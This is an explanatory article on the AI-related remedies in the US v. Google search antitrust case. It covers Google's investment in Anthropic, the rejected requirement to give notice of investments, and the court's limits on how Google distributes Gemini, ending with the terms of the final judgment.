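# Google's opposition to AI-related remedies in the US v. Google search antitrust case

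## The search case and how AI entered it

*United States v. Google LLC* is an antitrust case about how Google distributes its search engine. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and 11 states filed it in October 2020 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Another 38 states and territories filed a parallel suit two months later, and Judge Amit Mehta heard the two together. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In the remedies phase, which would decide what Google must do about it, the DOJ and the states (the plaintiffs) asked for orders that extended well into artificial intelligence (AI), and Google opposed most of them. The plaintiffs wanted to limit Google's investments in AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and the contracts that put Google's Gemini app on phones. They also wanted Google to share search data that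 rival chatbots could use.

### The liability finding

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids a company to gain or keep monopoly power by shutting rivals out, though dominance itself is legal. After a trial that ran from September to November 2023, Mehta held on August 5, 2024 that Google had violated Section 2 in two US markets. One was general search services, meaning search engines such as Google Search or Bing that answer queries of every kind from an index of the web. The other was general search text advertising, the text ads that appear with the results. He found no monopoly power in a broader market for all search advertising.

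Google kept its position through contracts that made it the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. It paid Apple and Mozilla a share of its advertising revenue to be the default in their browsers, Safari and Firefox. Android phone makers signed distribution agreements that covered Google's apps and were exclusive in practice. Google also shared revenue with phone makers and wireless carriers in return for placement, under agreements that generally barred them from preloading or promoting a rival search service.

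Mehta restated the contracts' effects in his remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Half of all US search queries ran through the defaults they covered. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. A search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they click. Microsoft would have needed 17.5 years to collect the click and query data that Google gathered in 13 months. Better results brought more users and more advertising money, which paid for the next round of contracts. Between 2009 and 2020, Google's share of general search rose from 80% to 89.2%.

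Mehta attributed only part of this to the contracts. He called Google's search engine the best in the industry, credited its engineers and business decisions, and accepted that Microsoft had hurt itself by coming late to mobile phones. This mix of lawful and unlawful causes later mattered a good deal in the argument over remedies.

### Timeline of the remedies phase

- October 8, 2024: the plaintiffs file a framework of possible remedies.
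- November 20, 2024: the plaintiffs file their initial proposed final judgment, a draft of the order they want.
- December 20, 2024: Google files its counterproposal.
- March 2025: both sides file revised proposals, the plaintiffs on March 7.
- April 22 to May 9, 2025: Mehta holds the evidentiary hearing, with testimony from nearly 50 witnesses.
- May 30, 2025: the lawyers make their closing arguments.
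- September 2, 2025: Mehta issues the remedies opinion.
- December 5, 2025: Mehta enters the final judgment, the binding order, with a second opinion explaining its wording.
- 2026: the case moves to the appeals stage.

### What an antitrust remedy may do

Much of the law here comes from the government's case against Microsoft around 2000. The federal appeals court in Washington decided that case, so its ruling binds Mehta. A remedy for unlawful monopolisation has three accepted aims: to open the market that the defendant closed, to deny the defendant "the fruits of its statutory violation", and to end any practice likely to produce a monopoly again. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the plaintiffs added a fourth aim, ending the monopoly itself. They had stopped relying on it by the closing arguments, and Mehta left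 open whether it was a proper aim.

Judge Mehta identified three fruits of Google's violation: a decade free from serious threats, the scale of its data, and its revenue. Cancelling contracts is not enough to deprive Google of the last two, but the law allows courts to go further. A court may forbid lawful conduct "of the same type or class" as the violation, so that the defendant cannot achieve the same result in a slightly different way. It may also impose new duties, as the Microsoft decree did when it required the company to disclose technical information to rivals, even though withholding that information had played no part in the finding against it.

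A court may not use the remedy to punish, to prop up a chosen competitor, or to ban every future breach of antitrust law. It must weigh the risk of stifling innovation. The relief must also fit the wrong, which is why causation was discussed at such length. A court may do less about Google's dominance the less the illegal contracts contributed to it.

The strictest rule concerns forced sales, or divestitures. In 2001 the appeals court threw out an order splitting Microsoft in two and wrote that such relief needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. Google took this to mean "but-for" proof that it would have lost its position without the contracts. It argued that the plaintiffs needed such proof for anything beyond a ban on the contracts. It pointed out that it already handled 80% of queries before the unlawful period began, and that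 the plaintiffs had never estimated what share would have gone to other search engines under non-exclusive deals.

Mehta rejected that reading. Nobody can reconstruct ten years of a technology market that never existed, and Google's own economic expert did not claim to be able to. Mehta preferred a sliding scale from a 2002 ruling on remedies in the Microsoft case, under which a more drastic order requires stronger evidence of causation. He thought the liability findings were strong enough to support at least some orders governing Google's conduct, but too weak to support a forced sale of the Chrome browser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he saw ample evidence that lawful strengths such as search quality and brand recognition had done much to keep Google dominant.

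### How AI became central

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the 2023 trial opened, and no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Mehta's 2024 ruling treated it as a technology that might transform search one day. According to Lima-Strong's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (2025), that ruling mentions ChatGPT twice and never mentions OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, a company whose chatbot answers questions from web sources, while the second ruling refers to generative AI 220 times under various names.

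By the spring of 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they had once looked up on a search engine, and the first witness at the remedies hearing made generative AI a central issue in the case. Google was also building the technology into search. In 2024 it had introduced AI Overviews, which appear above the search results and use a language model to summarize them, and it had since added a more conversational AI Mode.

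The plaintiffs feared that Google would do with chatbots what it had done with search, and Mehta wrote that the remedies phase had become as much about preventing that as about competition among search engines. Google saw the new AI companies as evidence that the market was opening without a court's help. As early as October 2024, Google warned in *DOJ’s radical and sweeping proposals risk hurting consumers, businesses, and developers* against the government "putting its thumb on the scale of this vital industry" before anyone knew which AI businesses would succeed.

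The two products overlap because of how a chatbot finds facts. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from patterns in its training data. Used alone, the model is a poor source of facts. It contains nothing more recent than its training data, and retraining takes weeks or months. When that data covers a subject poorly, the model can also generate a plausible falsehood, known as a hallucination.

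Developers reduce both problems by "grounding" the model in an outside source, often the web. The system turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to a search engine. It then feeds material from the results to the model, which uses that material to write an answer, commonly with links. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing for this, and Gemini uses Google's own search technology. The model treats the search results as fact, so poor results make its answers worse.

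A grounded chatbot therefore competes with search engines for some questions while depending on one to answer them. Witnesses from both Google and OpenAI compared the two products to a Venn diagram. People also use chatbots to write code or make images, which traditional search engines do not do. As of early 2025, chatbots had replaced little of the searching people do to reach a particular website or to shop.

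Whether a partial overlap could justify AI remedies was a real legal question. Within days of the plaintiffs' first draft, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had asked how relief aimed at AI could cure a monopoly in search if Mehta had found that AI did not constrain Google's search engine (ITIF, 2024). Google similarly argued in court that generative AI products belonged to neither of the two monopolised markets and were not part of the plaintiffs' theory of liability.

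Mehta again relied on the 2002 Microsoft ruling. The judge in that case had extended the remedy to server computing, which the liability trial had not covered, after asking whether it could function much like the older products and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. Mehta decided that chatbots met that test because, like search engines, they can answer a wide range of requests for information. He contrasted them with Branch, a search-related start-up that the plaintiffs had presented at the liability trial as a victim of the contracts. He had dismissed that claim because Branch's chief executive said its product did not overlap with web search.

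This reasoning seems sound, and it answers ITIF's objection, since a product too weak to constrain Google in 2023 may still be the one most likely to do so later. But it shows only that a remedy can cover AI, and each proposal still had to fit the violation.

### The proposals and Google's answer

The plaintiffs' main demands concerned search itself: the sale of Chrome, a possible later sale of the Android operating system, and a payment ban, which would have stopped Google paying partners for distribution. Their drafts also contained these AI-related proposals:

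- Investments, November 2024 draft: Google must give up its interests in rival makers of "query-based" AI products and acquire no new ones.
- Investments, March 2025 draft: Google must instead notify the plaintiffs 30 days before closing certain AI and search deals.
- Distribution: Google must not use exclusive or conditional contracts to place the Gemini app and Google Assistant, its voice assistant.
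- Self-preferencing: Google must not use Gemini or its other products to favour its own search engine and search ads.
- Data: Google must share parts of its search index and its user data with qualified competitors, rivals approved to receive them.
- Syndication: Google must license its search results and search text ads to those competitors.
- Publishers: Google must let websites keep their content out of AI training and AI-generated answers.

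Google replied that the whole programme had little to do with the ruling. In November 2024, the company said in *DOJ’s staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America’s global technological leadership* that the plan would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence" and went "miles beyond the Court's decision". A month later Lee-Anne Mulholland, its vice president for regulatory affairs, announced Google's counterproposal in *Our remedies proposal in DOJ’s search distribution case*, writing, "This is a case about contracts." She argued that if the DOJ had thought Google's development of AI was anticompetitive, it could have sued over that, but it had not.

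Google therefore proposed a three-year injunction against exclusive contracts, with annual compliance reports and an internal compliance officer. The plaintiffs wanted up to ten years. Under Google's proposal, phone makers could license its app store without installing Search or Chrome. Apple and Mozilla could choose different default search engines for different devices or for private browsing, and could change their choice every year. Google could keep paying all of them for placement. The plaintiffs proposed much the same prohibitions, but said that these alone would only "maintain the status quo".

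The December 2024 version of Google's own draft already provided that phone makers would not have to carry Gemini, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Offers Its Required Remedies In DOJ Antitrust Case* (2024) reported. In its later briefs, Google conceded that a court could restrict how it distributes Gemini and Google Assistant, because such contracts would be the same type as the unlawful ones. It did not concede this about its investments in other AI companies.

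## Google's investments in AI companies and the Anthropic stake

Google owned part of Anthropic throughout the remedies phase, and for a few months the plaintiffs wanted the court to make it sell its stake. In March 2025 they withdrew that demand and asked instead for advance notice of future deals. Judge Mehta refused that request.

### The proposed ban on AI investments

The November 2024 draft covered more than AI companies. As the U.S. Department of Justice later summarised it, the draft would have kept Google from "owning or acquiring any investment or interest in" its rivals in search and search text ads, companies that distribute search, and rival makers of query-based AI products or advertising technology. Because the draft banned owning as well as acquiring, Google would have had to sell its existing shares in such companies. People put questions to Anthropic's Claude much as they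 do to a search engine, so MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* described a sale of the Anthropic stake as a possible outcome of the case.

Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*, which relayed court documents obtained by the New York Times, reported that Google held 14% of the company after deals worth more than $3 billion. Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to cap the stake at 15%, and Google planned to invest about $750 million more in September 2025 to reach that limit. Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. It did have a right to be consulted on certain significant business issues, as The Edge Singapore reported, and Anthropic had signed a major cloud computing agreement with Google before the investment. In the same week that the plaintiffs filed their draft, the UK's antitrust regulator decided that the deal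 did not warrant further review.

The plaintiffs reasoned that if people increasingly search through AI products, a company with a successful chatbot is both a possible rival to Google and a route to users. AI companies need a great deal of money, and Google had plenty, some of it earned through the monopoly. An order that dealt only with distribution contracts would therefore leave Google free to gain influence over such a company by investing in it.

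Google's argument began with the violation, which had involved distribution contracts and no investment in any AI company. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's summary, Google also maintained that generative AI was already highly competitive and that further restrictions would put it at an unfair disadvantage there. On those premises, the investment ban would have taken money out of a market that needed no remedy. Google had warned of this "chill" on investment when the draft appeared.

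The weakest part of the plaintiffs' argument was the claim that Google's investment gave it influence over Anthropic. Google had no vote and no director on the board, so its shares gave it few ways to steer the company. Anthropic's reliance on Google's computing probably gave Google more leverage, and a forced sale of the shares would have left the computing contracts in place. Cutting off one of Anthropic's main investors could also have weakened a company that might take users away from Google. Mehta later named Claude among the chatbots that had begun to replace some searches.

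### Anthropic's request to take part

On February 14, 2025, Anthropic applied to participate in the case as an *amicus curiae*, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket sheet for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. An amicus offers the judge arguments without becoming a party to the case. With the application, Anthropic filed a declaration by Tom Brown, one of its co-founders (MediaPost wrongly called him its chief executive). The public versions of both documents were redacted.

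Brown told the court that Anthropic would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to sever its relationships with AI start-ups. A forced sale would understandably worry a private company that depends on raising capital, because about a seventh of its shares would come onto the market at once and every buyer would know that Google had to sell. The sale price might then affect Anthropic's next funding round. Anthropic was also closely tied to its two large investors, Google and Amazon. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reported that Anthropic told the court it had "committed extensively" to both companies' chips and used their cloud services.

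The parties then disputed how Anthropic could participate. Apple had earlier asked to intervene, which would have let it present live witnesses and cross-examine those of other parties. Mehta had refused, but had allowed Apple to submit sworn statements and a written argument. Anthropic asked for the same terms. On February 28 the plaintiffs said they did not object to a brief but did object to Brown's written testimony. *DOJ Opposes Anthropic's Amicus Bid In Google Search Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported the DOJ's complaint that Anthropic was using an amicus request to gain an intervenor's privileges without intervening. The distinction has some substance, since a judge can base findings of fact on testimony but not on an amicus's arguments.

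On March 7 the plaintiffs filed a revised proposal that dropped the forced sale. They said evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but did not specify the consequences in that passage. They still worried about Google's potential to "use its sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies", so they now asked for notice of future deals. Anthropic's complaint about losing an investor fits the description of an unintended consequence, but the plaintiffs did not attribute the change to Anthropic.

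Anthropic did not withdraw. It filed a reply the same day, its lawyers had to address the request at a status conference on March 10, and it filed a further report four days later. It told Mehta that its participation was still needed, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention in US DOJ's Google search case still needed, company says*. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) explained that the company's concern was now the notification requirement.

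In early April, Mehta denied Anthropic's request to intervene. He wrote that neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest in Anthropic again, and that "the adverse consequences that Anthropic fears may therefore never come to pass" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with Google's reported plan to invest $750 million in Anthropic that September. Mehta may have regarded that money as part of an existing arrangement, which a rule about future deals might not cover. Anthropic still filed an amicus brief a month after the denial.

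### How investment notification would have worked

The plaintiffs modelled their substitute on ordinary merger reporting. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large acquisition must notify the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission and wait, normally 30 days, before completing it. The wait gives officials time to identify a harmful merger while they can still prevent it. In 2025 the requirement could apply only to transactions worth at least $126.4 million.

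The plaintiffs wanted Google to follow a similar procedure for deals that the Act did not catch. Three kinds of transaction would have counted:

- buying any interest in a company, or any part of it;
- entering a new joint venture, partnership or collaboration;
- expanding an existing one.

The duty would have applied if the other company competed with Google in general search or search text ads, or if it controlled a generative AI product or a "search access point" (the plaintiffs' term for a place where people can start a search, such as a browser). At least 30 days before closing a deal, Google would have had to send the DOJ and the states the information that the merger rules require. If the plaintiffs asked for more, Google could not have closed until 30 days after it had supplied everything. Deals already reportable under the Act would have been exempt, so that Google would not have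 to file twice.

Suppose that in June 2025 Google had agreed to buy 5% of the voting shares of a chatbot start-up worth $1 billion. The $50 million price is well under the threshold, so under the ordinary rules Google could have closed the deal on the day it signed. Under the proposal, if Google had filed notice on June 2, it could not have closed before July 2. If the plaintiffs had asked for documents and Google had finished producing them on June 20, the earliest closing date would have moved to July 20. If the price had been $200 million, the ordinary rules would normally have applied, and the proposal would have added nothing.

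The Act covers purchases of voting securities and assets, so shares that carry no vote for directors, like Google's in Anthropic, generally fall outside it whatever they cost. The plaintiffs mostly presented their proposal as a way to learn about small transactions, and in closing argument their lawyer described it as the Act's approach without the thresholds. But the proposal covered "any interest," so it would also have applied to a purchase of non-voting shares worth billions of dollars. For a company that invested as Google had in Anthropic, the exclusion of non-voting shares was arguably a more important gap in the existing law than the thresholds. Mehta did not discuss it when he ruled on the proposal.

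The terms "partnership" and "collaboration" were broader still, because they applied even when Google bought no shares. Read literally, they could have required Google to give notice before expanding a cloud computing arrangement with an AI developer. The proposal gave the plaintiffs information and a month to act on it, but no veto.

### The arguments over notification

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) called the notice requirement "minimally burdensome" and defended it as a guard against circumvention. The rest of the judgment would restrict how Google treated competitors. Google might avoid those restrictions by buying a small AI company or gaining influence over it as an investor, and the plaintiffs might learn of it too late. With notice, they could step in before a deal undercut the judgment.

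Anthropic made the opposite case in its amicus brief, filed on May 9, 2025, the last day of the evidentiary hearing. It was one of more than a dozen outside briefs, and Law360 listed it under "Anthropic PBC, et al.", so Anthropic had at least one co-signer. Anthropic argued that the requirement would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies and would probably deter such investments altogether (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

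The effect of a month's delay would depend on the deal. Buyers in large mergers routinely accept one. A start-up choosing between investors might well prefer one that can pay at once, and Google might decide that a small stake was not worth a filing to an agency that was suing it. More evidence would be needed to show that Google would stop investing in small AI companies. Anthropic also clearly had an interest in keeping Google's money easy to obtain.

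The plaintiffs responded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) by quoting Lorin Hitt, an economist who testified for Google, as saying that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI". Hitt had described an industry with many sources of funding and ready access to data, skilled staff and computing power. If he was right, AI companies could find other investors when the notice rule deterred Google from investing.

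This criticism was fair, because Google could not easily describe the AI industry as well funded and also as fragile enough for a notice rule to damage it. But evidence about the industry as a whole does not show that a particular start-up could replace Google as an investor, since Google may offer computing power along with cash. Hitt's account of a well-funded, competitive industry also weakened the case for monitoring Google's investments so closely. If AI companies had plenty of other investors, Google would find it harder to control the industry by buying stakes in them.

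A more serious gap in the plaintiffs' proposed findings was that the section on notification gave no example of Google using an investment to weaken a rival or get around a restriction. The section took up three of more than 900 numbered paragraphs. Two argued that the rule would do little harm, and the third stated that Google already led in search-related generative AI and wanted to build more of it into its search engine.

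### Why Mehta rejected it

Mehta rejected the proposal in about two pages of the remedies opinion, mainly because a remedy must fit the violation. He wrote that the liability ruling "involved no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture by Google". Granting the request would mean trying to restrain future antitrust violations unrelated to the unlawful acts, which a court may not do.

Mehta also relied on the 2002 Microsoft ruling. The states that pursued that case had asked the court to make Microsoft report investments of any size 60 days in advance. The industries they listed included computer manufacturing, telecommunications, cable networks, and finance and insurance. The judge found the request so remote from Microsoft's violation that she could not see how it would serve the aims of an antitrust remedy. Mehta acknowledged that the Microsoft request was "significantly broader" than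 the one before him, but thought the same criticism applied.

The plaintiffs had anticipated the point about fit, citing the appeals court's 2004 decision in the Microsoft litigation, which allowed "forward-looking provisions" such as the order to disclose technical information. They also cited consent decrees in which courts had approved similar duties, including a 2019 decree that required Bayer and Monsanto to notify the government before taking a financial interest in companies that dealt in digital agricultural products or certain seeds.

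The consent decrees give the plaintiffs little support, because defendants agree to consent decrees and Google was resisting this order. The Bayer decree also differs because it settled a merger challenge, so a duty to report further acquisitions followed naturally from the original complaint.

The 2004 decision is better authority for the plaintiffs, and Mehta did not answer it in his discussion of notification. A few pages later, when he rejected their proposals on self-preferencing, he quoted another passage from it, in which the appeals court warned that a judge who tries to block "untraveled roads" has less discretion because there are no liability findings to rely on. That passage also supports his result on investments. The disclosure order in Microsoft helped rivals enter the market that Microsoft had closed, whereas notice of Google's investments would have alerted the plaintiffs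 to a kind of conduct they had never proved, without helping anyone enter a market.

Mehta's reasoning is less convincing where he equated a duty to report with an attempt to restrain. Google could have made any investment after waiting a month, and the plaintiffs would still have needed legal grounds to stop it. His comparison with Microsoft also overlooked that a rule about companies in search, search ads and generative AI is obviously connected to a search monopoly, unlike a rule about insurance companies. He had himself accepted that generative AI belonged in the remedy. The plaintiffs weakened their case in closing argument, when their lawyer said that notice would let them understand "how a marketplace is evolving at a time of great change". That made the rule sound like general monitoring, which the states had wanted in the Microsoft case.

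On balance, Mehta seems to have reached the right result on the evidence he had. Google could misuse an investment most directly by attaching exclusive terms to it, for instance by requiring an AI company to use only Google's search engine in a product that people search from. Restrictions on exclusive distribution contracts could address much of that without any rule about investments. Google might still use its position as an investor to make a rival compete less hard. That is an antitrust concern, but it is different from the conduct at issue in the trial, and the government can still sue over it. Without the notice rule, though, the government may first learn of a non-voting investment when the companies announce it.

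### Google's investments since the ruling

When Mehta turned Anthropic away, he thought a future investment by Google might never happen. About a year later, on April 24, 2026, Anthropic announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation. Google would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The first $10 billion was about three times what Google had reportedly spent on its whole stake by early 2025, but at the new valuation it bought a little under 3% of the company.

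Google also agreed to support a large increase in Anthropic's computing capacity, expanding an existing arrangement between Anthropic, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported. Amazon had announced its own large investment in Anthropic days earlier. If Mehta had adopted the plaintiffs' proposal, Google would probably have had to give notice of the computing arrangement because it expanded an existing collaboration, and of the shares too if they carried no votes. A 30-day wait seems unlikely to have deterred Google from a commitment of this size. However, Anthropic's 2025 warning concerned Google's investments in smaller AI companies, and Anthropic was no longer one by April 2026.

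## Limits on how Google distributes Gemini

Mehta regulated how Google gets its Gemini chatbot onto other companies' phones and browsers, though he refused to regulate Google's investments. Google had conceded that he could regulate distribution, but the parties disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Mehta mostly sided with the plaintiffs.

### The Samsung agreement and other early deals

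Google's most important Gemini contract was with Samsung. It took effect on January 1, 2025 and runs to the end of 2027, with an automatic extension through 2028. According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google pays Samsung only for phones and tablets that meet certain conditions. On a new device, Samsung must preinstall the Gemini app and place it in the app tray, either in alphabetical order or beside the Google Play Store icon. Gemini must open when the user holds down the side key or says "Hey Google" or "Hey Gemini". If the hardware allows, Samsung must also install Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the device, and AICore, the Android software that supports it.

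In return, Google pays Samsung in three ways. Samsung receives a fixed monthly sum, which varies with how much people use Gemini. It also receives a bounty for each device activated, which depends on the country and whether the device is new. Finally, it gets a share of what Gemini earns from advertising and subscriptions on those devices. The court redacted the amounts.

Samsung may still work with other AI companies, for example by putting a rival chatbot on the home screen or assigning it a different button or voice command. The contract also lets the parties leave once a year. These terms make it much looser than the search contracts that Mehta found illegal. But Samsung cannot give the side key to one company and the voice command to another and still collect Google's money for Gemini. Google's newer search contract with Samsung, signed in April 2025, was more flexible. Under it, Google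 paid Samsung separately for each access point (a place on a device where a person can start a search or open an assistant).

Motorola signed smaller deals. Under one, Google gave it marketing money for the last seven months of 2024 and barred it from spending that money on other companies' assistants. Under another, Motorola put the Gemini app on the home screen of four devices and earned a bounty on Gemini subscriptions. A third provided money for marketing Gemini during 2025.

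Motorola was also unsure whether working with another AI company would breach its search contract. On April 17, 2025, days before the remedies hearing, Google wrote to Motorola, AT&T and Verizon to clarify that they could preinstall rival AI products and keep their share of search revenue. They also no longer had to carry Google Assistant to be paid for other placements. Mehta attributed these changes to the lawsuit.

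In its post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the Gemini deals followed "a similar playbook" to the illegal search deals. Its best evidence was a single contract Google had considered, which would have combined preinstallation and exclusivity for Search, Chrome and its AI products in return for a share of revenue. Google paused the idea after the liability ruling. This suggests that legal risk had restrained Google, which is a good reason to put the restraint into a court order. The plaintiffs also noted that Google was paying far more for distribution than Gemini earned from subscriptions. This is weaker evidence, since companies often spend heavily to launch a product before it makes money.

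### Whether the order could cover AI

Google's concession covered only its distribution contracts, and the company still objected to including AI elsewhere in the judgment. Mehta therefore applied the test from the 2002 Microsoft ruling. He cited Google's draft order as evidence that chatbots could function like search engines. The order described the rival AI services it would protect as chatbots that answer questions on a wide variety of topics, much as he had described search engines. For evidence that chatbots threatened Google, he relied on Eddy Cue, an Apple executive who testified for Google. Cue said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Cue did not think existing search companies could compete with Google to be Safari's default, but thought that companies like OpenAI and Perplexity might. Mehta added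 that Google was merging the two technologies by building AI Overviews and AI Mode into its search engine.

Cue's testimony also supported Google's argument that AI was already making search competitive, but Mehta was not persuaded that this made further remedies unnecessary. AI had improved search but had not yet changed who controlled it. Microsoft believed that AI had closed the quality gap between Bing and Google on desktop computers, yet no new distributor had made Bing its default. Neeva, a search start-up built on AI, had shut down its search engine because it lacked distribution.

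### What the September ruling banned and allowed

Mehta used Google's proposed injunction as his starting point. As he summarised it in the remedies opinion, Google may not:

- sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app;
- make a licence for the Play Store or any other Google app depend on the partner carrying Gemini;
- make payment for placing one Google app, such as Search, depend on placing another, such as Gemini;
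- make payment depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year;
- stop a partner from also distributing another company's search engine, browser or generative AI product.

Google may still pay partners to preinstall Gemini or place it prominently. Mehta refused to ban payments mainly because losing Google's money would hurt device makers, browser developers and consumers.

He also tightened Google's draft, which would have let browser developers promote rival search engines but did not mention rival AI products. He added those products and specified that Google may not make an exclusive deal with Apple for any generative AI product, whether in Safari or on an Apple phone or computer. The draft covered the existing Gemini app, and he asked for a definition that would also cover products Google might launch later.

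### Gemini in Google's own products

Google owns Chrome, so it can put Gemini there without a contract. The plaintiffs feared that Google would turn to its own software once it could no longer buy exclusive placement. They asked for a ban on self-preferencing, meaning the use of one Google product to favour another. Their examples included the "@Gemini" shortcut in Chrome's address bar, which sends a user's question to Gemini, and the choice of Gemini as the browser's main AI agent.

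Mehta rejected the ban. The plaintiffs had always known that Chrome used Google Search by default and had never alleged that this was illegal, so he had no violation on which to base the ban. He also thought it would handicap Google against competitors that distributed AI through their own products. Meta offered its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI offered Grok through X, Microsoft had built Copilot into Edge and Bing, and Perplexity had just launched its own browser.

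Mehta also sided with Google on AICore, which one witness, James Mickens, called a "gatekeeper" to the specialised chips that AI models use on a phone. Mehta accepted testimony from Google that other models could access those chips without AICore, and noted that some devices already ran more than one model.

About 20% of US searches go through Chrome's default setting, and this part of the ruling still lets Google promote Gemini to those users without paying anyone or letting rivals bid. Mehta acknowledged that Google might try to get around the judgment and said he could modify it if compliance became a problem.

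### The fight over the wording

Mehta told the parties to turn his opinion into an agreed text. They could not, and on September 17, 2025 they filed competing drafts.

The plaintiffs' definition of a generative AI product covered anything that "involves or makes use of" generative AI. Google (2025) objected in its brief that this would include Gmail, Photos and Drive, none of which competes with a search engine. Under the definition, Google could not have made a licence for its video-calling service depend on a licence for Drive. Google also noted that the judge in the Microsoft case had refused to extend protection to products, such as handheld devices, that did not pose the same threat as the original ones.

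Google proposed narrower terms, but Mehta thought they might miss future products that were not mobile apps, so he combined the two drafts. Under his definition, a generative AI product can take any form, including a feature inside another product, but its principal functions must include "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics" from a broad range of public information. This definition covers ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but not a tool in Gmail that only drafts messages. The compromise follows from his reason for including AI, which was its overlap with search.

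The sharper argument was over tying, or making one product available only with another. Google's draft would have stopped it from tying any of its apps to Search or Chrome, but its ban on tying Gemini covered only licences for Search, Chrome and the Play Store. Google could still have told a phone maker, in Mehta's example, "We'll license Google Maps but only if you also distribute Gemini." He called this "a semantic head fake" in his December opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

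Google's draft had some basis in the September opinion, where Mehta had described these narrower provisions and then said the court would accept Google's terms. But in the opinion's opening summary, he had banned tying "any other Google application" to Gemini. He resolved the inconsistency by explaining that he had adopted remedies as general concepts and had not approved either side's text.

Google also argued that it had no market power in chatbots. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market and Gemini had 7%. Google said that a company that far behind should be free to try creative licensing, and that tighter rules could hinder competition. Mehta replied that a remedy can cover products in which the monopolist has no market power, because the remedy is meant to stop the same conduct from recurring in a closely related field.

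Gemini's small share was only part of the issue, because tying usually depends on the seller's power over the product the buyer wants, which here would be Maps or YouTube. Google's better argument was that the court had never found those apps essential to phone makers, though it had found that the Play Store was. Mehta made no new findings on this point. He relied on his power to ban conduct of the same type as the violation, and on the rule that doubts about a remedy are resolved against the company that broke the law. These grounds are enough to justify the ban legally, but they don't establish how much harm tying Maps to Gemini would have done.

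At the October 8 hearing, Google's lawyer said that Microsoft tied its Copilot chatbot to other applications and that Google should be able to do the same. Mehta found no evidence of this beyond the lawyer's statement. He added that the remedies were meant to help others compete and did not have to keep Google equal to its rivals. In his September ruling on self-preferencing, by contrast, he had refused to bar Google from a practice its rivals used. The two decisions are compatible, but mainly because they concern different conduct. Building Gemini into Chrome is a decision about Google's own product, whereas tying Maps to Gemini would use a contract to control what another company puts on its phones, as the illegal search agreements did.

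### The terms of the final judgment

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) treats Gemini almost the same as Search and Chrome. Google "shall not condition the licensing of Google Play or any other Google application" on a partner carrying a Google generative AI product. It also may not make a payment or licence depend on a device maker or carrier "refraining from developing, distributing, preloading" or otherwise using a rival's AI product.

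The parties disputed the words "shall not condition". Google wanted the ban to cover only agreements that contained a tying term. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google could then refuse to license the Play Store to a phone maker that declined its other apps, without writing the condition down. They claimed that in a meeting Google had reserved the right to do this, which Google firmly denied. Google worried that an employee's stray remark during negotiations could put it in contempt of court. Mehta thought that unlikely and chose the plaintiffs' wording, because a refusal to deal can exclude rivals as effectively as a signed contract.

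The parties also disagreed about contract length. Google wanted to keep multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee, which it said would give them more choice. The plaintiffs feared that Google would discourage partners from leaving, such as by raising its payments every year. Mehta required that any agreement to pay for Gemini's placement "terminates no more than one year after the date it is entered". He had found at the liability stage that partners tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, partners must negotiate again and rivals know when to prepare a bid, though they may still be unable to outbid Google.

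The plaintiffs won stricter limits on Google's deals with Apple and browser developers than they had first requested. They based their first draft on a reading of the September opinion that allowed Google to buy the default on every iPhone in the country. When Mehta told them at the October hearing that he had not intended looser rules for Apple, they submitted a stricter version, which he adopted over Google's objection. Google may pay Apple to make Gemini the default in one place, such as Siri, but may not make that payment depend on another default on the same device or on any other device. Similar rules apply to browser developers, although Mehta accepted that a company like Mozilla, which only makes a browser, may not be able to vary its default from one device to another.

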